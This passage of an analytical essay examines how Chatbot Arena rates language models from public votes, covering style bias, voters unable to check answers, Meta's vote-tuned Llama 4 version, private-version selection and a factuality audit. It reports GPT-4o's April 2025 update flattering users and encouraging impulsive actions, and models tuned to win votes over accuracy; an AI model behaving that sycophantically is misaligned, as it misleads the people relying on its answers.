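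Because the fit treats each model's strength as constant, LMSYS also began to rate versions of the same product separately. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was rated 1201 and the June version 1152. The June version might have been worse, or the voters and their questions might have changed in the meantime, so LMSYS put the March version back on the site. After 1,000 new votes, it was still doing well.

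### What the margin of error covers

Ratings based on a sample of votes depend partly on chance. One way to estimate how much is to resample the votes at random, allowing repeats, fit the ratings again, and do this many times to see how much they vary. Chiang and colleagues later replaced this with a formula whose intervals remain accurate in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry formula is only roughly right. If two models are only 10 points apart, it takes about 4,600 direct votes before a 95% interval for the win rate excludes an even split, although results against other opponents also help. When Chiang and colleagues applied their method to 213,576 past votes, GPT-4-Turbo was clearly first, but Google's Gemini Pro could have been anywhere from sixth to eighteenth.

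The interval accounts for chance variation in who voted and what they asked, but not for anything the votes have in common, such as most voters overlooking the same kind of mistake.

### One strength per model, and voters who average out

A model's single rating is an average over whatever mix of requests visitors bring, but its strength relative to other models can vary widely by topic. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge the answers of GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations, equivalent to Elo leads of nearly 600 points and about 20. Thirty prompts per topic is a small sample, and the judge was itself a version of GPT-4, but these limitations are unlikely to explain a difference that large.

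The Bradley-Terry formula also has no term for the voter. It treats every vote on a pair of models as a toss of the same weighted coin. This works when differences between voters average out, as they often do. If tastes differ, the rating reflects the average taste, which is a reasonable thing to measure. Voters who choose at random shrink the gaps between models but don't change their order, as long as they do so equally for all models.

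The assumption fails when voters differ in what they can check. As in the methotrexate example, those who can't check an answer go by style, so their mistakes tend to favour the same model. Suppose one voter in ten can check answers about medicines, and these voters prefer model A 80% of the time because it is right more often. The other nine prefer model B 55% of the time because of its style. Model A then gets 48.5% of the votes. It leads by about 240 rating points among voters who can check, but trails by 10 in the pooled rating. After 100,000 such votes, the margin of error would be about two points either way, so the leaderboard would show a statistically significant lead for model B.

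### The case for votes

The founders still had good reasons to rely on the public. Visitors bring new questions every day, so there is no answer key to leak and little for a model to memorise. In its policy for the site, LMSYS (2024) promised to share only 20% of the vote data, to reduce the risk that developers would fit their models to it. The questions also vary widely. Chiang and colleagues sorted them into 600 topics, including poetry, database queries, recipes and medical questions, and the largest topic made up only 1% of the total. Because ratings are relative, they also have no maximum for models to reach, unlike scores on fixed tests.

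Expert grading was hardly available as an alternative to public voting. According to ZDNet Korea's account of *Gaming the Arena* (Hind, 2025), a media researcher's study of the site, co-founder Ion Stoica said that the team had asked experts to grade answers, but almost all of them declined for lack of time. In the same account, Angelopoulos objects to experts on principle, because he thinks the world is turning against the idea that they should be the final judges of everything and that people without a doctorate can have valuable opinions. Stoica's reason is more convincing for questions of fact, but it would not hold if someone paid the experts enough to make time.

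If the aim is to build something people like using, votes measure that. The founders called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" on a conference slide. LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, argues that because preferences are subjective and diverse, everyone should be able to contribute theirs. Angelopoulos was more modest in the interview, saying that the site represents the people who vote on it, not the world, and that a fixed test can show how well a model knows historical facts. Even Singh, Nan and colleagues, who criticise the site's dealings with developers in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), think that large-scale evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal when done right.

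Choices between two answers also proved steadier over time than marks out of ten would have been. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. It rose even when the votes came from the same internet address, so people were apparently becoming harder to please as they got used to better models. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. A mark out of ten from 2023 would therefore have meant something different a year later. However, a ranking based on votes would also stay steady if voters kept overlooking the same mistakes.

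### The check against experts

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of the votes. They randomly selected 160 past votes (possibly 160 for each pairing; the wording is ambiguous) in which GPT-4-Turbo, the top model at the time, was paired with either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, then compared the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They were told to check facts carefully with a search engine, and they took three to five minutes for each comparison.

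The experts agreed with the voters between 72.8% and 83.1% of the time, and with each other 89.8% of the time in one pairing and 79.4% in the other. Chiang and colleagues call this high agreement, but voters and experts all preferred GPT-4-Turbo most of the time, and people who share a favourite will often agree even if they notice different things. Against Llama-2-13B, voters chose GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time and the first expert chose it 89.4% of the time. If their choices had been independent, both would have picked it in 72.6% of cases and both would have rejected it in 2.0%, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time. The table gives this chance level for each comparison, which is approximate because the paper doesn't explain how ties were counted.

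| Who agreed | Against Llama-2-13B | By chance | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and first expert | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Voters and second expert | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

Agreement with voters was no better than chance in one of the four comparisons, and it beat chance by more than ten points in only one. With 160 votes, each agreement rate could be off by six or seven points, so the exact figures don't mean much. Still, always picking GPT-4-Turbo without reading the answers would have matched the first expert's choices more often than the voters did.

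Some disagreements didn't involve a mistake. In one case, both models correctly answered a multiple-choice question about plants that a student had pasted in. One used four words and the other gave a long explanation, and a reader could reasonably prefer either. But Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference between the two kinds of agreement to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

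Individual votes matter less to a leaderboard than the order they produce. The voters, like the experts, put GPT-4-Turbo well ahead of both rivals, though by a smaller margin. Its 81.2% win rate against Llama-2-13B among voters amounts to a lead of about 250 points, while the experts' choices imply a lead of 330 to 370.

### Why the result does not carry over to later models

The graduate students read carefully and could search the web, which was probably enough for most of what people asked in 2023, but they were not experts in the subject of each question. Half an hour of searching had helped people from outside the field very little in GPQA, so students who checked for a few minutes would have missed many errors on questions of that kind. The test therefore shows how voters compare with more careful generalists.

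The prompts were a random sample of what visitors typed, and many were easy. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, had a language model label a million prompts against seven criteria, such as whether they required domain knowledge or technical accuracy. Only about a fifth met at least six. Greetings like "hello" were so common that thinning out the most repeated prompts removed 8.6% of all votes.

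As models improve, nearly all of them handle easy requests well, so votes on those become a matter of taste, and differences in ability show up on harder requests. Li and colleagues already saw this in May 2024, when a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was about level with an early GPT-4 on English prompts overall but ranked much lower on hard ones. One of their hard prompts asks how to mix a nutrient solution for growing lettuce at home, with precise amounts of each nutrient. Someone who needs to ask that can't tell from the answer whether the amounts are right, though they may find out later from how the lettuce grows. A separate leaderboard for hard prompts counts only the votes on those prompts, but the people who asked still cast them.

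The models in the test also differed greatly in quality. GPT-4-Turbo's share of the votes was 6 to 13 percentage points lower than its share of the experts' choices, depending on the pairing and the expert. A gap of that size doesn't change the ranking when the share is around 80%. But two models 20 Elo points apart should split the votes 53 to 47, and the same gap could then matter a great deal, depending on its cause. Inattentive voting would shrink the better model's lead without reversing it, while a shared preference for more polished answers could put the worse model ahead. The 2024 test can't distinguish between these causes, because GPT-4-Turbo's lead was large enough that neither would have reversed it.

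## 2024 to 2025: votes reward style and developers tune for votes

In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI, shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many people who had used Claude found its low rank hard to believe. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) attributed much of the result to voters favouring long, heavily formatted answers. The earlier check against experts could not rule out that experts and voters shared a taste for polish. LMSYS now tried to estimate from the votes how strong that taste was.

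### Style as a term in the formula

The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit predicts a vote from the gap between two ratings, *A* − *B*. LMSYS added a bonus for style, *S*:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(*A* − *B* + *S*)/400))

*S* = *g*₁*z*₁ + *g*₂*z*₂ + *g*₃*z*₃ + *g*₄*z*₄

Each *z* measures how far the two answers differ in one visible feature. The four features are length in tokens (words or pieces of words), headers, bold passages and lists. For length,

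*z* = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)/(length of A's answer + length of B's answer)

and LMSYS then rescaled the result so that the features are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Twenty extra tokens give 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. The fit chooses the weights *g* together with the ratings, so that all of them jointly make the recorded votes as probable as possible.

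Length had by far the largest weight. In rating points, LMSYS's estimates are about 43 for length, 5 for lists, 4 for headers and 3 for bold text. If LMSYS rescaled by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gets 56% of the votes when the two models are otherwise equal. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the weight for lists rose from 5 points to 19, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

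Suppose two models split their votes evenly, but one model's answers are always longer by that same amount. The old fit gives them equal ratings. The new fit rates the wordier model 43 points lower, because it tied only with the help of the extra length. Adjustments like this moved several well-known models in the rankings.

| Model | Rank on all prompts, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
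|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

(LMSYS also wrote that Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, which its own table of ranks doesn't bear out.)

The corrected rating still measures preference. It estimates which model people would vote for if the answers looked alike, and a voter who misses an error will miss it in a plain answer too. The two answers about methotrexate were equally long and equally well organised, so every *z* would be zero and the wrong answer would win by the same margin as before. The four features also leave out confident tone, and crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment had reported fewer errors in answers that sounded confident. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*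 later added emojis and how positive an answer sounds to the features.

Style control can also take away credit that a model deserves. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that explains its steps is both longer and better. Votes alone don't show whether people liked the extra length or its content, and LMSYS said it would need randomised trials to find out. The correction is still useful because it showed that some high ranks depended heavily on presentation, and it made padding a less reliable way to climb the corrected list.

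### Llama 4

In early April 2025, Meta released the Llama 4 family of models. One of them, Maverick, took second place on the leaderboard, by then called LMArena (Arena since January 2026), but the ranked version was different from the one Meta had released. According to Tweakers' *Meta gebruikte aparte versie van Llama 4 om hoog te scoren*, Meta had mentioned this in the small print, and Arena had no explicit rule against it.

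Arena responded on 8 April with a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. It wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a model customised to optimise for human preference. Arena promised to tighten its policy and published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental Maverick's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Meta's launch text, which Willison also quotes, had credited a score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", so a careful reader could have known that this version was different, but not how it differed.

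Arena then tested the released version. Tech Edition reported in *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* that the model ranked 32nd, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed the episode with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a few weeks later, when the released Maverick ranked 35th. In the passage that Willison quotes, Zuckerberg said it had been relatively easy for his team to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning. He thought many benchmarks were easy to game and named Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a great model that was nowhere near first place. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different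 models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun's is one former insider's account, but it is consistent with what Arena had published.

Two versions of one model ended up thirty places apart. This doesn't show that the experimental version was less accurate, because the published votes record only which answer people preferred, and they may have liked it partly for good reasons, such as clearer explanations. Zuckerberg's remark that the tuning was easy and that Meta chose to ship something else is more telling, because a developer who considered the votes a good measure of quality would have shipped the version that won them.

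### The GPT-4o update

Later the same month, OpenAI had a similar problem that didn't involve a leaderboard. ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An update to GPT-4o, the model most of them used, added these ratings as another reward signal in training. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which researchers call sycophancy.

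OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the sycophantic update passed review. Before a launch, OpenAI runs fixed tests, has experienced staff talk to the model, and gives it to a small number of users to compare with the old version. The fixed tests looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the good test results and user feedback, despite the testers' vague unease.

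By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. In its second, it said that several changes had each looked beneficial on its own but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the problem worse, because users can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

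Unlike the paid raters in the earlier experiments, ChatGPT's users were asking about their own lives, yet they still rewarded answers that served them badly. Someone who describes a business plan benefits from hearing the truth about it but also strongly wants to hear that it is good, and an untrained reader can't easily tell whether the praise is deserved.

User feedback helped make the problem obvious within three days of the full launch. Flattery is fairly easy to recognise once a model flatters everyone about everything. Wrong information about a drug interaction would not show up in the same way, because most people who received it would never know it was wrong.

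OpenAI changed its release procedure more than its feedback signals. It said it would treat behaviour problems, including hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, as grounds for blocking a launch even when user comparisons look good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early phase in which volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to give more weight to what its testers notice by hand, and to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily than immediate reactions. Most of these changes shift influence from user votes to people whose job is to recognise a good answer.

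### Private versions and the best of many tries

Meta entered other unreleased models besides its experimental Maverick. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues combined records of two million votes on 243 models with contests collected from the site between January and March 2025. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. A developer could enter many versions under false names, compare their scores, and release only the best, leaving the other scores unpublished.

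The highest of many scores is higher than a typical one partly because of luck. If a developer enters the same model several times, chance will give one copy a better score than the others, but that advantage fades as new votes come in. Real differences in how much voters like each version also raise the top score, and that part of the advantage lasts.

Singh and colleagues tested both cases on the live site with Cohere's Aya-Vision models. Two identical copies of the smaller model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine in between. Given the margin of error for each score, the first gap could easily be luck. The second gap is about 38 points, plus or minus roughly 34, so it is probably real but could be much smaller.

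They also simulated the gain from using more versions, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. If the versions' scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of twenty is 1.87. The two results would therefore require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, and the simulation does not establish which is realistic.

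Arena made this objection in a point-by-point reply and called the spread arbitrary. By its own analysis, testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks to nothing as fresh votes arrive. That figure is plausible for the gain from luck, since a rough calculation for 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each gives 12 to 14 points. But it leaves out the lasting gain from choosing among versions that voters like to different degrees. Arena answers that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that the purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

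Whether this is right depends on how closely votes follow quality. Suppose a developer has twenty versions of a model, and *ρ* is the correlation between their vote scores and how often they are correct. The version with the most votes will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean in votes and 1.87*ρ* above it in correctness. If *ρ* is 0.5, the developer gains nearly one standard deviation of correctness, which supports Arena's argument. There is no expected gain in correctness if *ρ* is zero. If the most convincing versions are also the most often wrong, *ρ* is negative and choosing by votes makes the product worse. Nobody outside the companies can estimate *ρ* for the 27 Meta versions, because their scores and answers are private.

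The two sides also disagreed about data. Every vote gives the developer of each model a real prompt. A developer that hosts its own model for the site sees all the prompts sent to it, while others may have to ask for a 20% share. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena put the share of all open models at 40.9% and accused the paper of leaving many of them out. But the paper's two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about how to label them. Arena doesn't deny that it shows some models far more often than others, but says it favours the best ones, whoever makes them, because visitors enjoy them more.

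Access to prompts could matter more than Arena's founders had expected. They had argued that a stream of new questions leaves little to memorise, but 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. To see how much a developer might gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of text, varying the share that came from Arena. They then compared each copy with one of Meta's small Llama models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site.

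| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The wins more than doubled while general knowledge stayed level or slipped a little. Arena objects that GPT-4o, not human voters, picked the winners on ArenaHard. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the public ranking. But that correlation comes from models in general, and it might not hold for a model trained on the same kind of prompts. The experiment makes it plausible that training on Arena data improves a model's results on Arena, but it doesn't measure by how much.

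Arena defends its policy on unreleased models as fair, saying that the policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that it publishes scores only for models the public can use. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that Arena's first responses did not address developers choosing the best of many versions. He suggested a footnote for each leading model giving the number of versions tested and their scores.

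Arena later promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. The new votes correct for scores that were high by luck during testing. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by limiting developers to, say, three private versions at a time and publishing every score. Arena's list of planned changes included neither, so developers can still gain by testing many versions and releasing the one voters prefer. Whether that gain reflects better quality is still disputed.

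Both sides had commercial interests. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and started the study after noticing that the site rarely showed its model. They disclose this, and Arena says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Arena itself became a business that sells evaluations to developers. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with and reported annualised sales above $30 million.

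### Careless and hostile votes

A leaderboard open to everyone also collects votes from people who don't care which answer is better, and perhaps from some who care only which model wins. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, estimated the effect of such votes using 55,000 published votes on 64 models. They treated these as honest, replaced some, and refitted the ranking for three models.

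| Model | Original rank | With 10% random votes | With 10% hostile votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |

Random votes moved one model up five places, another down five, and left the third where it was. These shifts were probably luck, since random votes favour no model and the models averaged about 1,700 votes each, few enough for closely ranked models to change places easily. Hostile votes, which always went to the model the attacker wanted to promote, raised all three. They are the more serious problem, because additional honest votes average out careless ones but only dilute a deliberate push. Zhao and colleagues also confirmed that a program could cast votes on the live site. They voted only for ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

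Such votes are hard to remove afterwards. Zhao and colleagues had four committed computer science students compare answers to broad questions, such as how to improve the education system, on five separate qualities. Although the students had unlimited time, they agreed little more than chance would predict. A site that discarded everyone who disagreed with the majority would therefore lose many conscientious voters. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking voters for reasons, which would discourage careless voting and give the site something to check.

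A few bad votes do more damage when the models are closely ranked. The Decoder describes a later analysis by Huang and colleagues, who looked for the smallest set of ratings whose removal would put a different model first. On most of the platforms they studied, that set was under 0.3% of all ratings. A ranking of basketball teams had the same weakness, as removing 17 of 109,892 games changed which team ranked first in NBA history.

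### Voters who cannot check and voters who do not try

The harshest criticism of Arena's voters came from Surge AI, which sells expert grading and so profits if developers stop trusting public votes. Surge reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. If each vote had only two possible outcomes, random choices would on average have agreed with Surge slightly more often than the voters did.

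The 52% figure is hard to interpret because Surge doesn't explain how it picked the 500 votes, who graded them, whether the graders could see the original vote, or how it treated ties. Surge might have found many disagreements simply because it looked at closely matched answers, on which reasonable people differ. The founders' own check had found far more agreement, though in contests with a clear favourite. The 52% is best read as a claim by an interested party and can't serve as the site's error rate.

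Surge gives two examples of voters preferring answers with errors they could have caught. In one, the winning answer said that Dorothy speaks a line in *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, though she says it on arriving in Oz. In the other, it said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. Anyone with the film can check the line, and anyone who remembers some school geometry can compare the pans. Surge writes that voters can't check facts "in two seconds", but a voter who spends only two seconds on these answers has chosen not to check. Paying voters, setting a minimum reading time or asking for reasons might encourage them to check.

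Surge treats careless voting and voters' inability to check an answer as one fault, and critics often add a third problem, developers who tune their models for votes. Each problem needs a different remedy. Arena could curb the tuning now by limiting private versions and publishing every score, and it could make careless voting rarer, regardless of what the models can do. Neither change would have helped the woman who asked about methotrexate, however carefully she read.

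Of these faults, only voters' inability to check answers gets worse merely because models improve and people ask them harder questions. If the share of voters who can recognise the right answer falls from one in five to one in twenty, the share of the other voters that the wrong answer needs falls from 62.5% to 52.6%, and a slightly warmer tone could win over that many. Voters who skim and pick the better-looking answer also lower this threshold, since they vote like people who can't check, and a developer who selects for votes will find whatever these voters like. If all the skimmers became careful readers, the threshold would rise again for the cake pan question but hardly at all for the drug interaction question, because few voters can check that answer however carefully they read.

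## 2025 to 2026: vote rankings bunch at the top and part from accuracy

When voters can't check the answers, a better model's lead may shrink, or it may reverse if the voters share a preference for the other model's style. Some arithmetic shows when to expect each outcome.

### What voters who cannot check do to a gap

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model is much better than another. Voters who can check the answers prefer it 76% of the time, which amounts to a lead of 200 rating points, and all other voters toss a coin. If *k* is the share of voters who can check, the better model receives this share of the votes:

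0.76*k* + 0.5(1 − *k*) = 0.5 + 0.26*k*

The better model gets 56.5% of the votes and leads by about 45 points when a quarter of the voters can check the answers, but gets 52.6% and leads by about 18 points when only a tenth can. A smaller lead also takes more votes to detect. The number needed grows roughly with 1/*k*², where *k* is the share of voters who can check, so with a tenth able to check, the site needs about 100 times as many votes as it would if everyone could. For a site that collects millions of votes, the main effect is that detecting the lead takes longer.

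If the voters who can't check instead prefer the worse model's style by 55 to 45, the better model's share of the vote becomes 0.76*k* + 0.45(1 − *k*), which is less than half when *k* is below about 16%.

| Voters who can check | Better model's lead if the rest toss a coin | Votes needed to detect that lead | Better model's lead if the rest favour the other's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 points | 14 | 200 points |
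| 50% | 92 | 57 | 74 |
| 25% | 45 | 230 | 19 |
| 10% | 18 | 1,400 | −13 |
| 5% | 9 | 5,700 | −24 |

As in the earlier examples, more votes would not repair the negative numbers in the last column.

Some real votes seem to depend on neither content nor style. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects the ratings for both preferences. It can do this because it knows which answer was on the left and who made each model, but it has no record of which voters could check an answer.

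### Prompts that read like an expert's

Arena has tried to identify votes from informed users by sorting their prompts. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, published in November 2025, describes how it uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to check each prompt, without the answers, for the reasoning and framing of an expert in the field. The model tagged about 5.5% of all prompts as expert, while about a third counted as "hard" under the older criteria.

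Scores on expert prompts were more spread out, with a gap of 84 points between the first and thirtieth models. Small samples can spread scores by chance, so LMArena drew 20 random samples with the same number of votes from the other leaderboards. The average gap in those samples was 56 points for all prompts and 66 for hard ones. A model with an 84-point lead would be expected to win 62% of the votes, modestly more than the 58% expected with a 56-point lead.

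The arithmetic would predict this if people who write like experts are more likely to be able to check answers. But models may differ more on difficult questions, which would widen the gaps even if the voters were no better informed. The wrong model can also lead by a wide gap, since a strong taste shared by voters separates scores too.

The tag describes the prompt, and nobody checks what the voter knows. In one tagged prompt, a user asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed point theorem and its use in proving that Nash equilibria exist. A student might type that before an exam, and someone who needs the explanation can't easily tell whether its proof is sound. In another, a user describes a random process on an infinite branching tree and asks for a probability to ten decimal places. The answer begins 0.5306, but a voter who hasn't solved the problem and sees two different numbers can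 tell only that at least one is wrong. In a third, about a rail incident, the user explains that "Clear on Main" means a track team is still on the line. That person evidently knows railways and can probably judge the answer. LMArena expects its tags to be looser and noisier than those of hired experts.

To check its Expert ranking, LMArena compared it with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks that uses experts' judgements. The two rankings share five models and agree on the order of nine of the ten pairs. LMArena didn't know whether the GDPval score for Claude Opus 4.1 came from a run with extended reasoning. If it didn't, the rankings agree on seven pairs. The agreement is encouraging, but several of the scores were closer together than their margins of error.

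A month later, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models on general and expert prompts, after correcting for style. xAI's Grok 4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were nearly level on general prompts, with 1465 and 1460 points, a gap that corresponds to Grok winning 50.7% of the votes. On expert prompts, which were a small part of the total, Opus 4.5 led by 1545 to 1440, which corresponds to winning about 65% of the votes.

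LMArena attributes such differences to the higher standards of "expert users". But Opus 4.5 could equally be much better at difficult requests, in ways any careful reader would notice. Models that reason at length before answering typically did better on expert prompts than on general ones, with a median gain of 15 points, while the others lost 9. This suggests that the answers differed in quality, though Opus 4.5 gained more without extended reasoning than with it.

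GPT-4o, which had flattered its users after an update that April, lost 29 to 39 points on expert prompts, depending on the version. Yet when LMArena sorted all prompts by occupation in November, it named GPT-4o among the models that scored highly in medicine and healthcare. Most voters can't check much of what a model says about medicine. The votes alone don't show whether they liked GPT-4o's manner or whether its answers to ordinary health questions were good.

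### Checking the claims instead of the voters

In *Factuality in the Arena* (July 2026), Arena acknowledged that people find some qualities of an answer hard to judge, and that votes may therefore not reflect whether its claims are true. It introduced a ranking that combines votes with an automated audit.

1. Arena draws a random sample of past contests.
2. It splits each answer into single claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. The default setting of a function in PyTorch, a programming library, qualifies. Whether the president is doing a good job does not.
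3. AI agents search the web and give each claim a probability of being true. Arena adjusts these probabilities against a set of claims with verified labels, so that of the claims rated 80% likely, for example, about 80% should be true.
4. It averages the probabilities in each answer, and the answer with the higher average wins the audit.
5. It fits one rating per model to the votes and the audit results together.

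The margin matters in step 4. If the averages of answers A and B are *a* and *b*, the audit gives A this share of a win:

1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)/*T*))

Arena sets *T* so that the audit results vary as much as the votes do. If *T* were 0.1, an answer averaging 95% would get 73% of a win against one averaging 85%.

The last step fits a composite Bradley-Terry model by minimising (1 − *w*) times the mismatch with the votes plus *w* times the mismatch with the audit. Arena sets *w* at 25%. If there were only two models, one with a share *V* of the votes and *F* of the audit wins would have a combined share equal to the weighted average 0.75*V* + 0.25*F*.

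In the earlier illustration with style preferences, the better model got 48.1% of the votes when a tenth of the voters could check the answers. It would regain the lead if it won more than about 56% of the audit. But if voters preferred the worse model two to one, even a perfect audit score would only tie the better model with the worse one. Arena says unfactual models will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard" at this weight. That is probably right where the vote is close, as it is among the leading models.

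An answer that makes no checkable claims can't lose the audit. If the rival answer's claims are mostly true, Arena records a tie, and if they are mostly false, the rival loses. If neither answer makes checkable claims, only the vote counts. A model that refused every request would therefore never lose the audit, and Arena relies on votes to penalize it.

### Popular models and factual ones

The audit covered about 130,000 contests from the text leaderboard and 40,000 from the leaderboard for models with web search. In the text contests, answers contained five checkable claims on average, and 87% of them were true. If errors fell at random, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. The real share may be lower because errors probably cluster in some answers and Arena's checking is strict, but voters clearly had plenty of errors to find.

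Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' vote scores and their factuality scores, and calls the two "largely orthogonal", meaning nearly unrelated. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality rose, though the effect differed by company.

| Company and models | Score as factuality counts for more |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT | rises or stays level |
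| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Grok | rises or stays level |
| Anthropic, Claude | falls or stays level |
| Google, Gemini | falls or stays level |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | falls heavily |
| Baidu, Ernie 5.1 | falls heavily |

Nearly every company's models had become more popular over time, but only OpenAI's had also become steadily more factual. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series from 2025, although voters preferred later ones.

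These results only partly match those from the expert prompts. Grok 4.1, which had lost points on expert prompts, was also much less factual than its predecessor, Grok 4. But Claude models, which had gained the most on expert prompts, fell or stayed level when factuality counted for more. Presumably people with difficult requests want other things besides true statements, such as sound reasoning or working code. Neither ranking can be treated as the correct one for judging the other.

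The weak correlation doesn't prove that voters overlook errors. They may notice small errors and not mind, and Arena points out that a long answer can win votes for being thorough while also containing more mistakes. The correlation will also be weak if models differ little in factual accuracy. Votes on pairs where only one answer contained a serious false claim would be more informative.

### What the web can confirm

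The audit would probably have caught the wrong answer about methotrexate, because the claim that a short course of trimethoprim is safe contradicts official guidance that a search agent can find. But the audit gives every claim the same weight, so the true claim about ibuprofen would count just as much. If the answer made nine true claims and the one dangerous one, it would average about 90%. It would lose narrowly to a fully correct answer, just as it would if its only error were a wrong date.

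An answer that left out the warning without calling the combination safe might contain no false claims. The audit also misses faulty reasoning and unwise advice if the individual facts are right. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a true claim as one that credible sources on the internet support. For many expert questions, such as those in GPQA or those that physicians sent to the drug information centre in Hannover, there may be no such source, so the audit is least able to check answers where voters need the most help.

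Web sources can also be out of date. The help page gives "The Eiffel Tower is 330 meters tall" as an example of a false claim, but this has been the tower's height since 2022, when a new antenna added six metres. A search agent could make the same mistake by relying on an old page. Calibration doesn't prevent this, because it corrects probabilities on average, not for each claim.

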